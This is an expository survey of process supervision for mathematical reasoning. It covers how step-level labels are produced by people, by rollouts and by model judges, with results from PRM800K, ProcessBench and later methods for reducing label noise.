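Stopping at the first mistake made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. Both kinds of supervision show whether a trace contains a mistake, and step labels add only where the first one is. When there is no answer key, the two also take a similar amount of work to label, since anyone deciding whether a trace is correct must look for its first mistake.

To avoid paying people to find obvious errors, Lightman and colleagues sampled many traces for each problem, scored them with their current verifier, and sent labellers the highest-scoring traces among those with a wrong final answer. They called these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The verifier must have scored at least one step in each of them wrongly, so labelling them was likely to improve it. They repeated this for ten rounds and retrained the verifier between rounds.

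This selection reduced the share of traces that ended in a correct answer from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. Even so, 74.1% of the labelled steps in the second phase were correct, because a faulty trace contributes all the good steps before its first bad one.

The result is closer to the setup in which Balcan and colleagues have the expert label whatever the learner is currently getting wrong than to the random sample of the generator's traces that their simplest theorem requires. Filtering for wrong answers also removes most traces that reach a right answer by bad reasoning, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. A verifier can still learn that crossing out digits is bad from traces where it makes the answer wrong, but it will see few examples where the answer is still right.

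To check the labellers, the researchers marked which steps in some traces it would be reasonable to call incorrect. Each candidate labelled 30 of these traces and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into every round, removed labellers whose work got worse, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. So the labels in PRM800K follow the standard of a small research team, which labellers learned through instructions and corrections. A pass mark of 75% also allows an error rate far above 1%, which would already be enough to make a learner fail if it has to fit every label.

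### Turning step labels into a score

The trained verifier gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues had to decide whether to count neutral as good or bad, and whether to multiply the step scores or take the lowest. They chose to count neutral as good and multiply the scores, but all four combinations selected correct answers between 77.4% and 78.2% of the time.

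Multiplying penalises length. If every step scores 0.98, a ten-step trace scores 0.82 and a thirty-step trace 0.55, although no step in either looks doubtful. Lightman and colleagues describe the bias as slight, and it may be when a verifier only picks among finished traces. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, argue that it matters more when the score is a reward, because the generator learns to write fewer steps. They take the $t$-th root of the product for a trace of $t$ steps:

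$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_t)^{1/t}.$$

Both traces above now score 0.98, but a long trace can also score well despite a bad step. If nineteen steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the product is 0.04 and its twentieth root is 0.85. One invalid step makes an argument invalid however many good steps surround it, so the product is closer to what a verifier of reasoning should measure. Li and colleagues also multiply the reward by a curve that, with their settings, peaks at about four steps. This adds a length preference that comes from the designers, not from the people who labelled the steps.

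### What the labels achieved

To test their verifier, which was trained on the step labels in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues held out 500 MATH problems and had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each. The verifier picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A verifier trained only on final answers did slightly better than taking the most common answer, but clearly worse than the one trained on step labels. The gap between the two verifiers widened as the number of candidate solutions grew.

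They also used 234 questions from exams published after the generator's training data had been collected, with 100 solutions to each. (Their text gives 224 questions, but their counts by exam add up to 234.)

| Exam | Step labels | Final answers only | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
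| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The results date from 2023, and the comparison is now more interesting than the scores. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't a clean test of process supervision against outcome supervision. First, the verifiers learned from different traces. The outcome-trained verifier had 100 random solutions per problem, more than ten times as many in total as PRM800K contains, while the process-trained verifier had a smaller set selected to be hard. Second, checking only final answers marks a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This may have handicapped the outcome-trained verifier, and it is debatable whether the fault lies with outcome supervision itself or with the dataset.

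Separating these factors with human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large verifier in place of human labellers. They trained three series of much smaller verifiers on the same traces. One series learned from the large verifier's step labels, another from only its verdict on whether the whole trace was sound, and the last from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The large verifier's overall verdicts also worked noticeably better than checked answers, so lucky solutions explain only part of the original gap. This is fairly good evidence that knowing where the error is helps, though the labels came from a model that imitates people.

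By an estimate from the same method, random traces would need about 2.6 times as many labels as traces selected for convincing wrong answers to reach the same performance. Retraining the model that selected the traces along the way, as the team had done for PRM800K, was unstable in these small experiments and brought no benefit.

In all of these tests, a program judged the chosen solution by its final answer. A verifier can do well on that measure and still accept bad steps. In an example from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, out of 30 possible outcomes, and answered 1/6. The verifier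 accepted this count, but Bob has two balls of the chosen colour after Alice's move, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

### A tie in grade-school mathematics

About six months before PRM800K appeared, Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Generators trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for generators trained to imitate the dataset's written solutions. When a verifier chose among candidate solutions, the error rates were 16.6% and 14.8%.

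Uesato and colleagues had people check reasoning traces that reached correct final answers. They found reasoning errors in 12.4% of these traces from the best generator trained only on final answers, and in 3.8% of those from a generator trained on gold traces and step labels.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the tie in final-answer performance between step labels and answer labels to the amount of labelling. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about one eightieth as many as PRM800K has. In the small-scale experiments, too, a few step labels led to similar performance to many answer labels, and step labels led to better performance than answer labels as the number of step labels grew.

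The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. In *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians checked traces with correct final answers and found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which contains Olympiad-level problems. On grade-school problems like those in GSM8K, a correct answer is already good evidence of correct reasoning, so step labels add little. This fits a result that surprised Uesato and colleagues. Their verifier trained on final answers made predictions that agreed more closely with human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. That seems much less likely on Omni-MATH, where just over half of the traces with correct answers contained an error.

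### One trace under three guidelines

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling screen with a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is $x$, then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, so $5x = 6x - 14$ and $x = 14$.

Suppose a generator adds a true remark that doesn't help solve the problem, and then fails to double the 7. Annotators would label this trace differently depending on which of three published guidelines they followed.

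In the appendix to the PRM800K paper, a step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative.

In PSPO, a step is positive if it is accurate and contributes to the correct answer, neutral if it is correct but doesn't help, and negative if it contains a logical, computational or factual error or is irrelevant to the question.

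In *AutoPRM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a first-significant-error rule that they used to label data for the verifiers they compared with their own method. Annotators look for the first step that contains incorrect reasoning or that a solver would have to revise to reach the correct solution. They label every step before it as correct and every step after it as incorrect.

Applying the three definitions as written gives these labels:

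| Step | PRM800K | PSPO | First significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the numerator be $x$, so the denominator is $3x - 7$. | positive | positive | correct |
| 2. Then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$. | positive | positive | correct |
| 3. The fraction 2/5 is in lowest terms. | neutral | neutral or negative | correct |
| 4. Cross-multiplying gives $5x = 2(3x-7)$. | positive | positive | correct |
| 5. So $5x = 6x - 7$. | negative | negative | incorrect |
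| 6. So $x = 7$. | no label | neutral or negative | incorrect |

Step 5 counts as an error under all three guidelines, but they differ on the idle remark in step 3 and on what follows the error. Under PSPO, a labeller marks step 3 neutral if they think it merely unhelpful, and negative if they think it irrelevant. Step 6 follows correctly from step 5 but reaches a false conclusion, and a PSPO labeller has to decide which matters more.

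Step 3 can also get very different scores depending on how neutral labels are counted. Suppose a verifier gives it a 10% chance of being positive, 88% neutral and 2% negative. Lightman and colleagues count neutral as good, so they would score the step 0.98. Li and colleagues use only the probability of a positive label, so they would score it 0.10. A generator trained on the second score would learn to leave out remarks like step 3. That might be welcome here, but a step that restates the problem could also be labelled neutral.

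Even a correct step can be labelled negative in PRM800K. If a generator skips a page of algebra and writes down the right result, the step can't be labelled neutral or positive because its computation isn't easy to verify. Under the first-significant-error rule, the same step is correct. PRM800K labels therefore depend partly on whether a step is true and partly on whether a reader can follow it. Both are worth teaching, but a negative label doesn't show whether a step is false or hard to follow.

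Lightman and colleagues also define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it marks ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under the appendix's definition, a misleading step would probably not count as "reasonable" and would therefore be negative. They say the neutral label lets them put off deciding how to treat ambiguity until they use the verifier. Putting it off is sensible when the choice changes the result by less than one percentage point, as it did on MATH, but the choice could matter more elsewhere.

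Chen and colleagues credit their rule to Uesato and colleagues, but under the original wording annotators judge whether the information in a step is incorrect, while under the newer wording they judge whether the reasoning is. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, by invalid reasoning, so an annotator who read the rules literally could accept the step under the original but would have to reject it under the newer version.

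### The size of a step

The labels also depend on where the steps begin and end. If steps 3 and 4 of the trace were combined, the resulting step would be labelled positive, and the idle remark would not get its own label. Combining steps 5 and 6 would mean that labellers no longer had to decide how to label a valid deduction from a false equation.

Zheng and colleagues faced this problem when they built ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 labelled traces for testing whether a model can find the first error. The traces came from twelve generators, some of which started a new paragraph every few words while others put several deductions in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model divide each trace again. The model changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped the traces whose final answer had changed.

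Smaller steps let people locate an error more exactly, but they aren't always better for solving problems. Chen and colleagues trained a model to break a problem into sub-questions, with a setting for how finely to divide it. On GSM8K, final answers were most accurate at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the full breakdown. Very small steps also make labelling harder, because two people who agree about what went wrong are more likely to mark different steps.

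Steps have become much larger in recent work. The long traces in *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) for problems from the AIME, a competition for high-school students, averaged 12,908 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 25.8 steps. That is about 500 tokens per step, whereas a step in the fraction problem is one short line. A step that long can contain a mistake and its correction, and a single label cannot represent both.

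### After the first error

ProcessBench includes a trace for finding a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 such that $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The generator correctly reduces $568^\circ$ to $208^\circ$. It then uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ to get $\cos(-28^\circ)$. The next step, $\cos(-28^\circ) = \cos 28^\circ$, is true, and the trace ends with $n = 28$. The correct answer is 152.

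The true equation comes after the error, so Uesato and colleagues' rule labels it incorrect. This is reasonable under their definition, in which the label judges whether the solution so far is sound. But someone who took the label as a judgement of the step alone would wrongly conclude that cosine is not an even function. Zheng and colleagues avoid the issue by asking only for the first error, and Lightman and colleagues avoid it by ending the labelling there.

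Neither approach suits models that write long traces and correct themselves. Suppose the fraction trace continued: "Check: 7/(21 − 7) is 1/2, not 2/5. I forgot to double the 7. So $5x = 6x - 14$, and $x = 14$." The first-significant-error rule would label this correction incorrect, like everything after step 5. In PRM800K it would have no label. Neither kind of label trains a verifier to score corrections highly, though noticing one's own mistakes is a large part of reasoning well.

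Yang and colleagues proposed two rules for such traces. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. In the extended fraction trace, "So $x = 7$" is incorrect and the step that corrects the mistake is correct.

Neither rule covers a step that only notices a problem. If the generator wrote "7/14 is 1/2, so something has gone wrong" as a separate step, that step would not build on the mistake, correct it or start again. Labellers would need another rule or would have to guess.

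A geometry trace in the same paper shows how awkward this can get. Chord AB of a circle cuts off an arc of 120 degrees, and C is a point on that arc, so angle ACB is 120 degrees. The model writes that the angle is 60 degrees, then correctly rejects this with "Wait, no", but settles on 60 again. If the rejection and the return to 60 are in one step, that step is labelled incorrect because it propagates the error. An outcome label might miss the mistake, because the question asks for the area of triangle ABC, and placing C on the longer arc, where the angle would be 60 degrees, gives the same area.

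Yang and colleagues tested whether three existing verifiers could handle self-correction. They used traces with correct final answers, some without errors and others with errors that the model later fixed. The best verifier accepted 98% of the error-free traces and 88% of the corrected ones, while another accepted 79% and 27%. The researchers treat rejections of corrected traces as failures, but the verifiers had learned from first-error labels to flag any trace containing an error. The test mainly shows that checking whether a trace contains a mistake is different from checking whether it ends up sound.

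Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model apply their rules and used its labels to train a verifier. People who reviewed a sample of o1's labels approved 96.3% of them, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. But the reviewers also read o1's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had labelled the steps themselves.

They then trained another verifier on the same traces but cut each one at its first error. With 64 candidate solutions per problem, the verifier trained on all the labels chose a correct answer for 79.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for the one trained on truncated traces. On the AIME problems from 2024, the figures were 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. When they added more truncated traces to make up for the missing labels, the second verifier matched the first on MATH. Labels after the first error therefore seem to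 make each trace more useful for training, but this experiment gives little reason to think that the verifier learns a better standard from them.

### How often experts agree

Zheng and colleagues took unusual care to get reliable labels for ProcessBench. All their annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam in the task. They still hesitated over hard problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The instructions list four kinds of error: faulty calculation, invalid logic, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Beyond these, annotators were to rely on their own expertise.

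Three experts labelled each trace. If they disagreed about where the first error was, or whether there was one, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, they discarded the trace. They discarded about 30% of traces in all. This table shows how often the first three experts agreed at once on the traces that remained:

| Source of problems | Traces with an error | Traces without an error |
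|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

This averages about 66% over the whole collection. The first three experts agreed on a little under half of everything they were given, including the discarded traces. Some of the disagreement surely comes from oversights that more careful reading would fix. Some probably comes from the standard itself, since how much justification a proof step needs is a matter of judgement even among mathematicians.

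Disagreement between raters also affects the results of Uesato and colleagues, who had two people rate each trace in their evaluation. For the generator with the lowest rate of reasoning errors, the reported 3.4% is an average. At least one rater found an error in 6.8% of its traces, and both did in none. For the best generator trained only on final answers, at least one rater found an error in 22.8% of traces, and both did in 2.1%. The ranking is the same either way, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether one rater or both must find an error for a trace to count as wrong.

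Zheng and colleagues discarded disputed traces. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier by removing the cases where the standard is least clear. They acknowledge that the discarded traces may include some of the hardest problems.

A model's score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of how often it correctly locates the first error in a faulty trace and how often it accepts a correct trace. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower of the two values, so a model that accepts every trace scores zero. In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. These models all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

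Zheng and colleagues also trained a verifier on PRM800K, which scored 56.5. On MATH problems it passed 90.1% of correct traces but found the right first error in only 48.0% of faulty ones, so its main weakness was missing errors. Three verifiers trained on rollout labels, which need no human labellers, scored between 26.6 and 31.5. This suggests that the human labels were worth paying for, although the verifiers started from different base models, which may explain part of the gap.

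## Step labels computed without people

Hiring people to label steps is slow and expensive, and few people can label the hardest problems. But most training problems in mathematics come with a known answer, and a program can check a model's answer against it at almost no cost. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used these known answers to label steps. They stopped a solution after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and counted how many of the finished solutions reached the known answer. The result is called a rollout label. The idea comes from game-playing programs that judge a position by playing on from it many times.

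### Finishing a solution many times

Take a problem and the first $t$ steps of a solution. A model, which Wang and colleagues call the completer, writes $N$ completions that end in the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$. If the known answer is $a^*$, the soft version of the label is the share of completions that reach it:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. This estimates the probability of eventual success, which is how *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines the quality of a step. The hard version is 1 if at least one completion reaches the known answer, and 0 if none does.

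Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then trained verifiers on the hard labels. One of these verifiers chose among 256 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and its choice was correct for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for a verifier trained only on final answers. In another test on MATH, training on rollout labels worked better than training on the human labels in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to a mismatch between PRM800K's traces, which GPT-4 wrote, and the weaker open models in their tests.

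### When the label is wrong

Suppose a step contains a mistake, but 3 of 8 completions correct it and reach the right answer. The step's hard label is then "correct". Now suppose another step is correct, but the problem is difficult and each completion has only a 0.2 chance of succeeding. All eight fail with probability $0.8^8$, or about 17%, and the step's hard label is then "wrong". The soft label doesn't help, since it is 0.375 for the flawed step and averages 0.2 for the correct one.

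With a higher threshold, the correct step would fail more often. If a step needed at least four successes out of eight, the flawed step would fail, but the correct step would also fail about 94% of the time.

If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

| Chance that one completion succeeds | 4 completions | 8 completions | 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
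| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 37.5% | 85% | 98% | almost 100% |

The table applies equally to correct and flawed steps. More completions make a correct step less likely to fail by chance, but they also make a flawed step more likely to pass. This probably explains a result from Wang and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a large completer, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time at four completions, and less often with more.

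A solution can reach the correct answer without correcting an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues illustrate their verifier with an exam question about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution their verifier picked gives the six-term sum as $108 + 30d$, where $d$ is the common difference. The correct sum is $108 + 15d$, but the verifier scored the step 0.85. The six-term and seven-term sums are equal exactly when the seventh term, $18 + 6d$, is zero, so an error in the six-term sum cancels out and needn't affect the answer. A completer that continues from this step can do everything else correctly and get the right answer.

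A rollout label therefore measures one model's chance of success from a given point. Replacing that model with a stronger one may change the label on the same step, even though the step is just as valid as before.

### The same solutions with different labels

Zheng and colleagues had found that verifiers trained on rollout labels located errors much less reliably than one trained on PRM800K, but those verifiers had started from different base models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, removed that difference. They started each verifier from the same model with 7 billion parameters. They also labelled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by asking a language model with 72 billion parameters to judge every step. These are the verifiers' scores on ProcessBench:

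| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. The human labels are for different traces, all on MATH problems, but they still led to the best results on the two harder collections.

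Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and badly on Olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct traces, compared with 97.1% for the verifier trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if the completer often failed on hard problems. For example, if its chance of success is 0.2 after each of five correct steps, at least one of those steps gets a hard label of 0 about 60% of the time.

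When Zhang and colleagues had the same verifiers choose among eight candidate solutions, the order was reversed. Verifiers trained on rollout labels chose correct answers 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. Still, the reversal makes sense because the test checks only the final answer. This suits a verifier trained to predict success, and a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

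Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 521 ProcessBench traces that reach a correct answer through a faulty step. A verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the faulty step in 3.8% of these traces, averaged over the four collections. The one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

They also noticed that in four published verifiers, the final step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. This may be partly due to how rollouts label steps. Once a solution has stated its answer, every completion has the same result, so the last step's label only records whether the answer is correct. A verifier can learn to predict that label by checking the answer, with little use of the reasoning that led to it.

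The choice of label also affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying step scores is reasonable if each score is the probability that the step is correct. But if each is the probability of eventual success, the product counts the same uncertainty at every step. A sound ten-step solution to a problem that the completer solves half the time could score as low as $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers trained on rollout labels chose solutions better when they used only the last step's score, whereas multiplying the scores or taking the minimum worked better with labels from people or the judge.

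### Adjusting for the difficulty of the problem

One remedy is to compare the completer's success after a step with its success on the bare problem. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, call the ratio of the two the step's contribution:

$$C_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate from the problem alone}}.$$

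They label a step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. If a completer solves a problem 80% of the time on its own and 37.5% after the flawed step, the ratio is 0.47 and the step counts as wrong. If it solves a harder problem 20% of the time both before and after a correct step, the ratio is 1 and the step counts as correct. The ratio can therefore fix both earlier failures, but it catches a flawed step only if the step cuts the success rate by at least half. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 would still count as correct, because it makes the right answer more likely.

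Sun and colleagues keep sampling until each completer has solved the bare problem more than ten times, which reduces the effect of unlucky samples. They also weight each completion by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found the text. They intend this to make the estimate more precise, but their formula gives more weight to less probable completions, which seems backwards.

To save computation, the method uses binary search to look for the first error. The search starts earlier in the trace for harder problems, where mistakes tend to come sooner. This generated 64% less text than checking steps in order.

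They then trained small verifiers from one base model on different datasets. On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on 50,000 of their labelled steps averaged 35.5, compared with 26.6 for the one trained on Math-Shepherd and 41.1 for the one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. When the verifiers chose among 128 candidate solutions, the one trained on the new labels did slightly better than the PRM800K one for two of the models generating solutions and slightly worse for a third. As in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, human labels helped more with finding errors than with choosing answers.

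### How much of the data is noise

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors in rollout labels by running four completers on ProcessBench, where experts had already marked the first wrong step. A completer may place the first error too early, usually because it can't finish a hard problem even from a correct start. It may also place the error too late, because it repairs the first mistake and fails only when further mistakes accumulate.

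Two of these completers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave the wrong position on 51.8% and 56.2% of the traces. Wang and colleagues reported a much better figure, 86% accuracy, but for single steps in easy problems. If each label in a five-step trace had an independent 86% chance of being right, at least one would be wrong 53% of the time.

Ding and colleagues use the completer's success rate on the bare problem, which they call its self-confidence, to decide how far to trust its labels. Their method has several parts:

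- It keeps only problems that the completer solves fairly often.
- It divides the soft label by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. A success rate of 0.3 after a step becomes 0.75 if the completer solves the problem 40% of the time.
- It uses these adjusted soft labels for the last few steps before the apparent error, where the true error is most likely to be, and hard labels elsewhere.

On ProcessBench, the method reduced the share of noisy traces to 29.4% and 19.1%. Part of the improvement comes from excluding problems on which a completer does badly. This is sensible if the aim is clean data, but it makes the labels most reliable for problems the model can already solve and least reliable for those where a verifier would help it most.

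A verifier trained on 197,000 samples labelled in this way averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Despite their similar averages, the two behaved very differently. On OlympiadBench, the new verifier found more of the errors (44.2% against 35.7%) but accepted only 47.8% of the correct traces, while the other accepted 87.3%.

Ding and colleagues also sorted 60 errors by type. Their verifier handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept. The sample is small, but it suggests that such labels may be less reliable for arguments in words, where most mistakes are logical or conceptual. Ding and colleagues also say that their method can't detect errors in a solution with a correct answer. If the completer usually solves the problem, the method uses such solutions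 as examples of correct reasoning without checking their steps.

### Discounting repaired mistakes

A larger completer doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K. The two matched about 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the completer. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did worse than one specialized for mathematics with 1.5 billion. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a flawed one.

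Their remedy is to have a second model check whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the earlier example, if all three successful completions explicitly correct the mistake, the count drops from 3 of 8 to 0 of 8, and the step is labelled wrong. The method can't help with the sum in the sequence problem or the crossed-out 6s, because a completion can succeed without mentioning either.

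This raised label accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer that Xie and colleagues used to build their training set. It raised the trained verifier's ProcessBench score much more, from 30.4 to 44.3. They then had the verifier score its own training data, replaced any label that differed from the verifier's score by more than 0.3 with that score, and trained again. They repeated this with limits of 0.2 and 0.1, reaching a final ProcessBench score of 57.4.

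A verifier can improve by correcting the labels it learned from. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, the verifier will mostly learn the pattern in the right ones, so it will tend to disagree with the wrong ones. But rollout errors are partly systematic, because they depend on which problems the completer can solve and which mistakes it can repair. A verifier that has learned these systematic errors will agree with the wrong labels and leave them uncorrected.

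In an example from Xie and colleagues, a trace factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37. The verifier trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. After being retrained on corrected labels, it gave the step 35.8.

### A model as the judge

A language model can also label steps by reading them, as in the second row of the table from Zhang and colleagues. This requires no completions and doesn't depend on whether a model can repair a mistake, but the accuracy of the labels is limited by how well the labelling model judges steps.

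Their judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, and its main fault was leniency. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 90.9% of the correct traces but located only 36.6% of the errors. The verifier trained on the judge's labels was even more lenient, accepting 95.4% of the correct traces and locating 22.3% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge both located the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a verifier trained on these did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels worked better than soft ones, which give many correct steps a score below 1.

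Agreement is useful because two labellers with different weaknesses seldom make the same mistake. Suppose each finds the right position 60% of the time, independently of the other, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong position 10% of the time. They then agree on 37.6% of solutions, and about 96% of those labels are right. If they make the same mistake more often, filtering by agreement removes fewer mistakes.

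In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the score of the much larger judge that helped label its data. So a filtered training set can convey a better standard than the judge applies on its own.

Bad reasoning that leads to a right answer will be rare in the filtered data. If a solution crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4, for example, the rollouts detect no error but a competent judge marks the step as wrong, so the filter discards the solution. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on this data found the faulty step in 53.9% of the ProcessBench traces of this kind, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. It had presumably learned to recognise bad steps from traces where they led to a wrong answer.

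### Labels without an answer key

All the rollout methods need a known answer, so they can't be used on questions without one. Gadetsky and colleagues train a verifier without known answers or step labels. They insert a plus sign after each step of a trace before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then compute the probability a language model gives these signs. For example, suppose a trace has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign after each step probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, given plus signs after the earlier steps. A first error at step 2 then has probability $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, while no error has probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \approx 0.25$. First errors at steps 1 and 3 have probabilities of about 0.1 each, so step 2 is the best guess.

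Scoring each trace separately in this way gave ProcessBench results between 26.6 and 49.8 on the four collections. Gadetsky and colleagues got results between 39.8 and 58.3 by scoring many traces jointly. They put the marked traces into one long text, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and trained a verifier to choose error positions that make all the signs probable together. The joint score can be high simply because every trace has its error marked at the same position, so they had to correct for this.

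When their verifier chose among eight candidate solutions, it picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on human labels. But all ten verifiers in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes good labels from bad ones. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a verifier can be useful without locating errors precisely. This is reasonable for a verifier used to pick answers, but less so for one used to teach someone which steps are valid.

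The traces came from PRM800K without the labels. Lightman and colleagues had chosen most of them using a check of the final answer and a verifier trained on human labels, so the training set still involved some human supervision.

### Where the judge's standard comes from

A judge gets part of its standard from its instructions, which raise the same wording questions as instructions for people, and the rest from its training. Gadetsky and colleagues describe scores like theirs as measuring how well a candidate fits the knowledge a model learned from its training text. For school algebra, that knowledge is a fairly good standard, because most published algebra is right and people who write about it agree on what counts as a mistake.

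For a disputed moral argument, the probability of a minus sign would presumably depend on how often writers reject arguments of that kind, and on any preferences the model's developers later trained into it. If utilitarians and their critics disagree about a step, the judge may give a probability of 0.5, or one near 0 or 1 that matches the more common view in its training text. Neither number would show whether the step is valid. A second judge would help only if it made different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share many of them. In mathematics, the rollouts provide an outside check because they depend on an answer that neither model chose.

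The researchers could measure the noise in their computed labels only because people had labelled some steps. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 themselves, Ding and colleagues used the expert labels in ProcessBench, and Xie and colleagues used PRM800K. Anyone using a model to judge philosophical arguments would need a similar set of expert labels to test it, and would have to decide how to handle arguments the experts disagree on.

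## Flawed reasoning as training data

People and programs can only mark mistakes if some traces contain them. In the hardest class of verifiers that Balcan and colleagues describe, one marked mistake resolves a question that many thousands of correct traces leave open. If a correct trace and a flawed one are almost identical, the boundary between what the standard permits and what it forbids must lie in the small difference between them.

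Suppose a generator is solving $2x + 6 = 10$ and has written "Move the 6 to the other side." It might continue with "$2x = 4$", which is correct, or with "$2x = 16$", which is wrong because the 6 should change sign. Linguists call two words that differ in one sound, such as "pat" and "bat", a minimal pair. The two versions of this solution are a minimal pair of traces because they differ only in one step, which is invalid in the second version.

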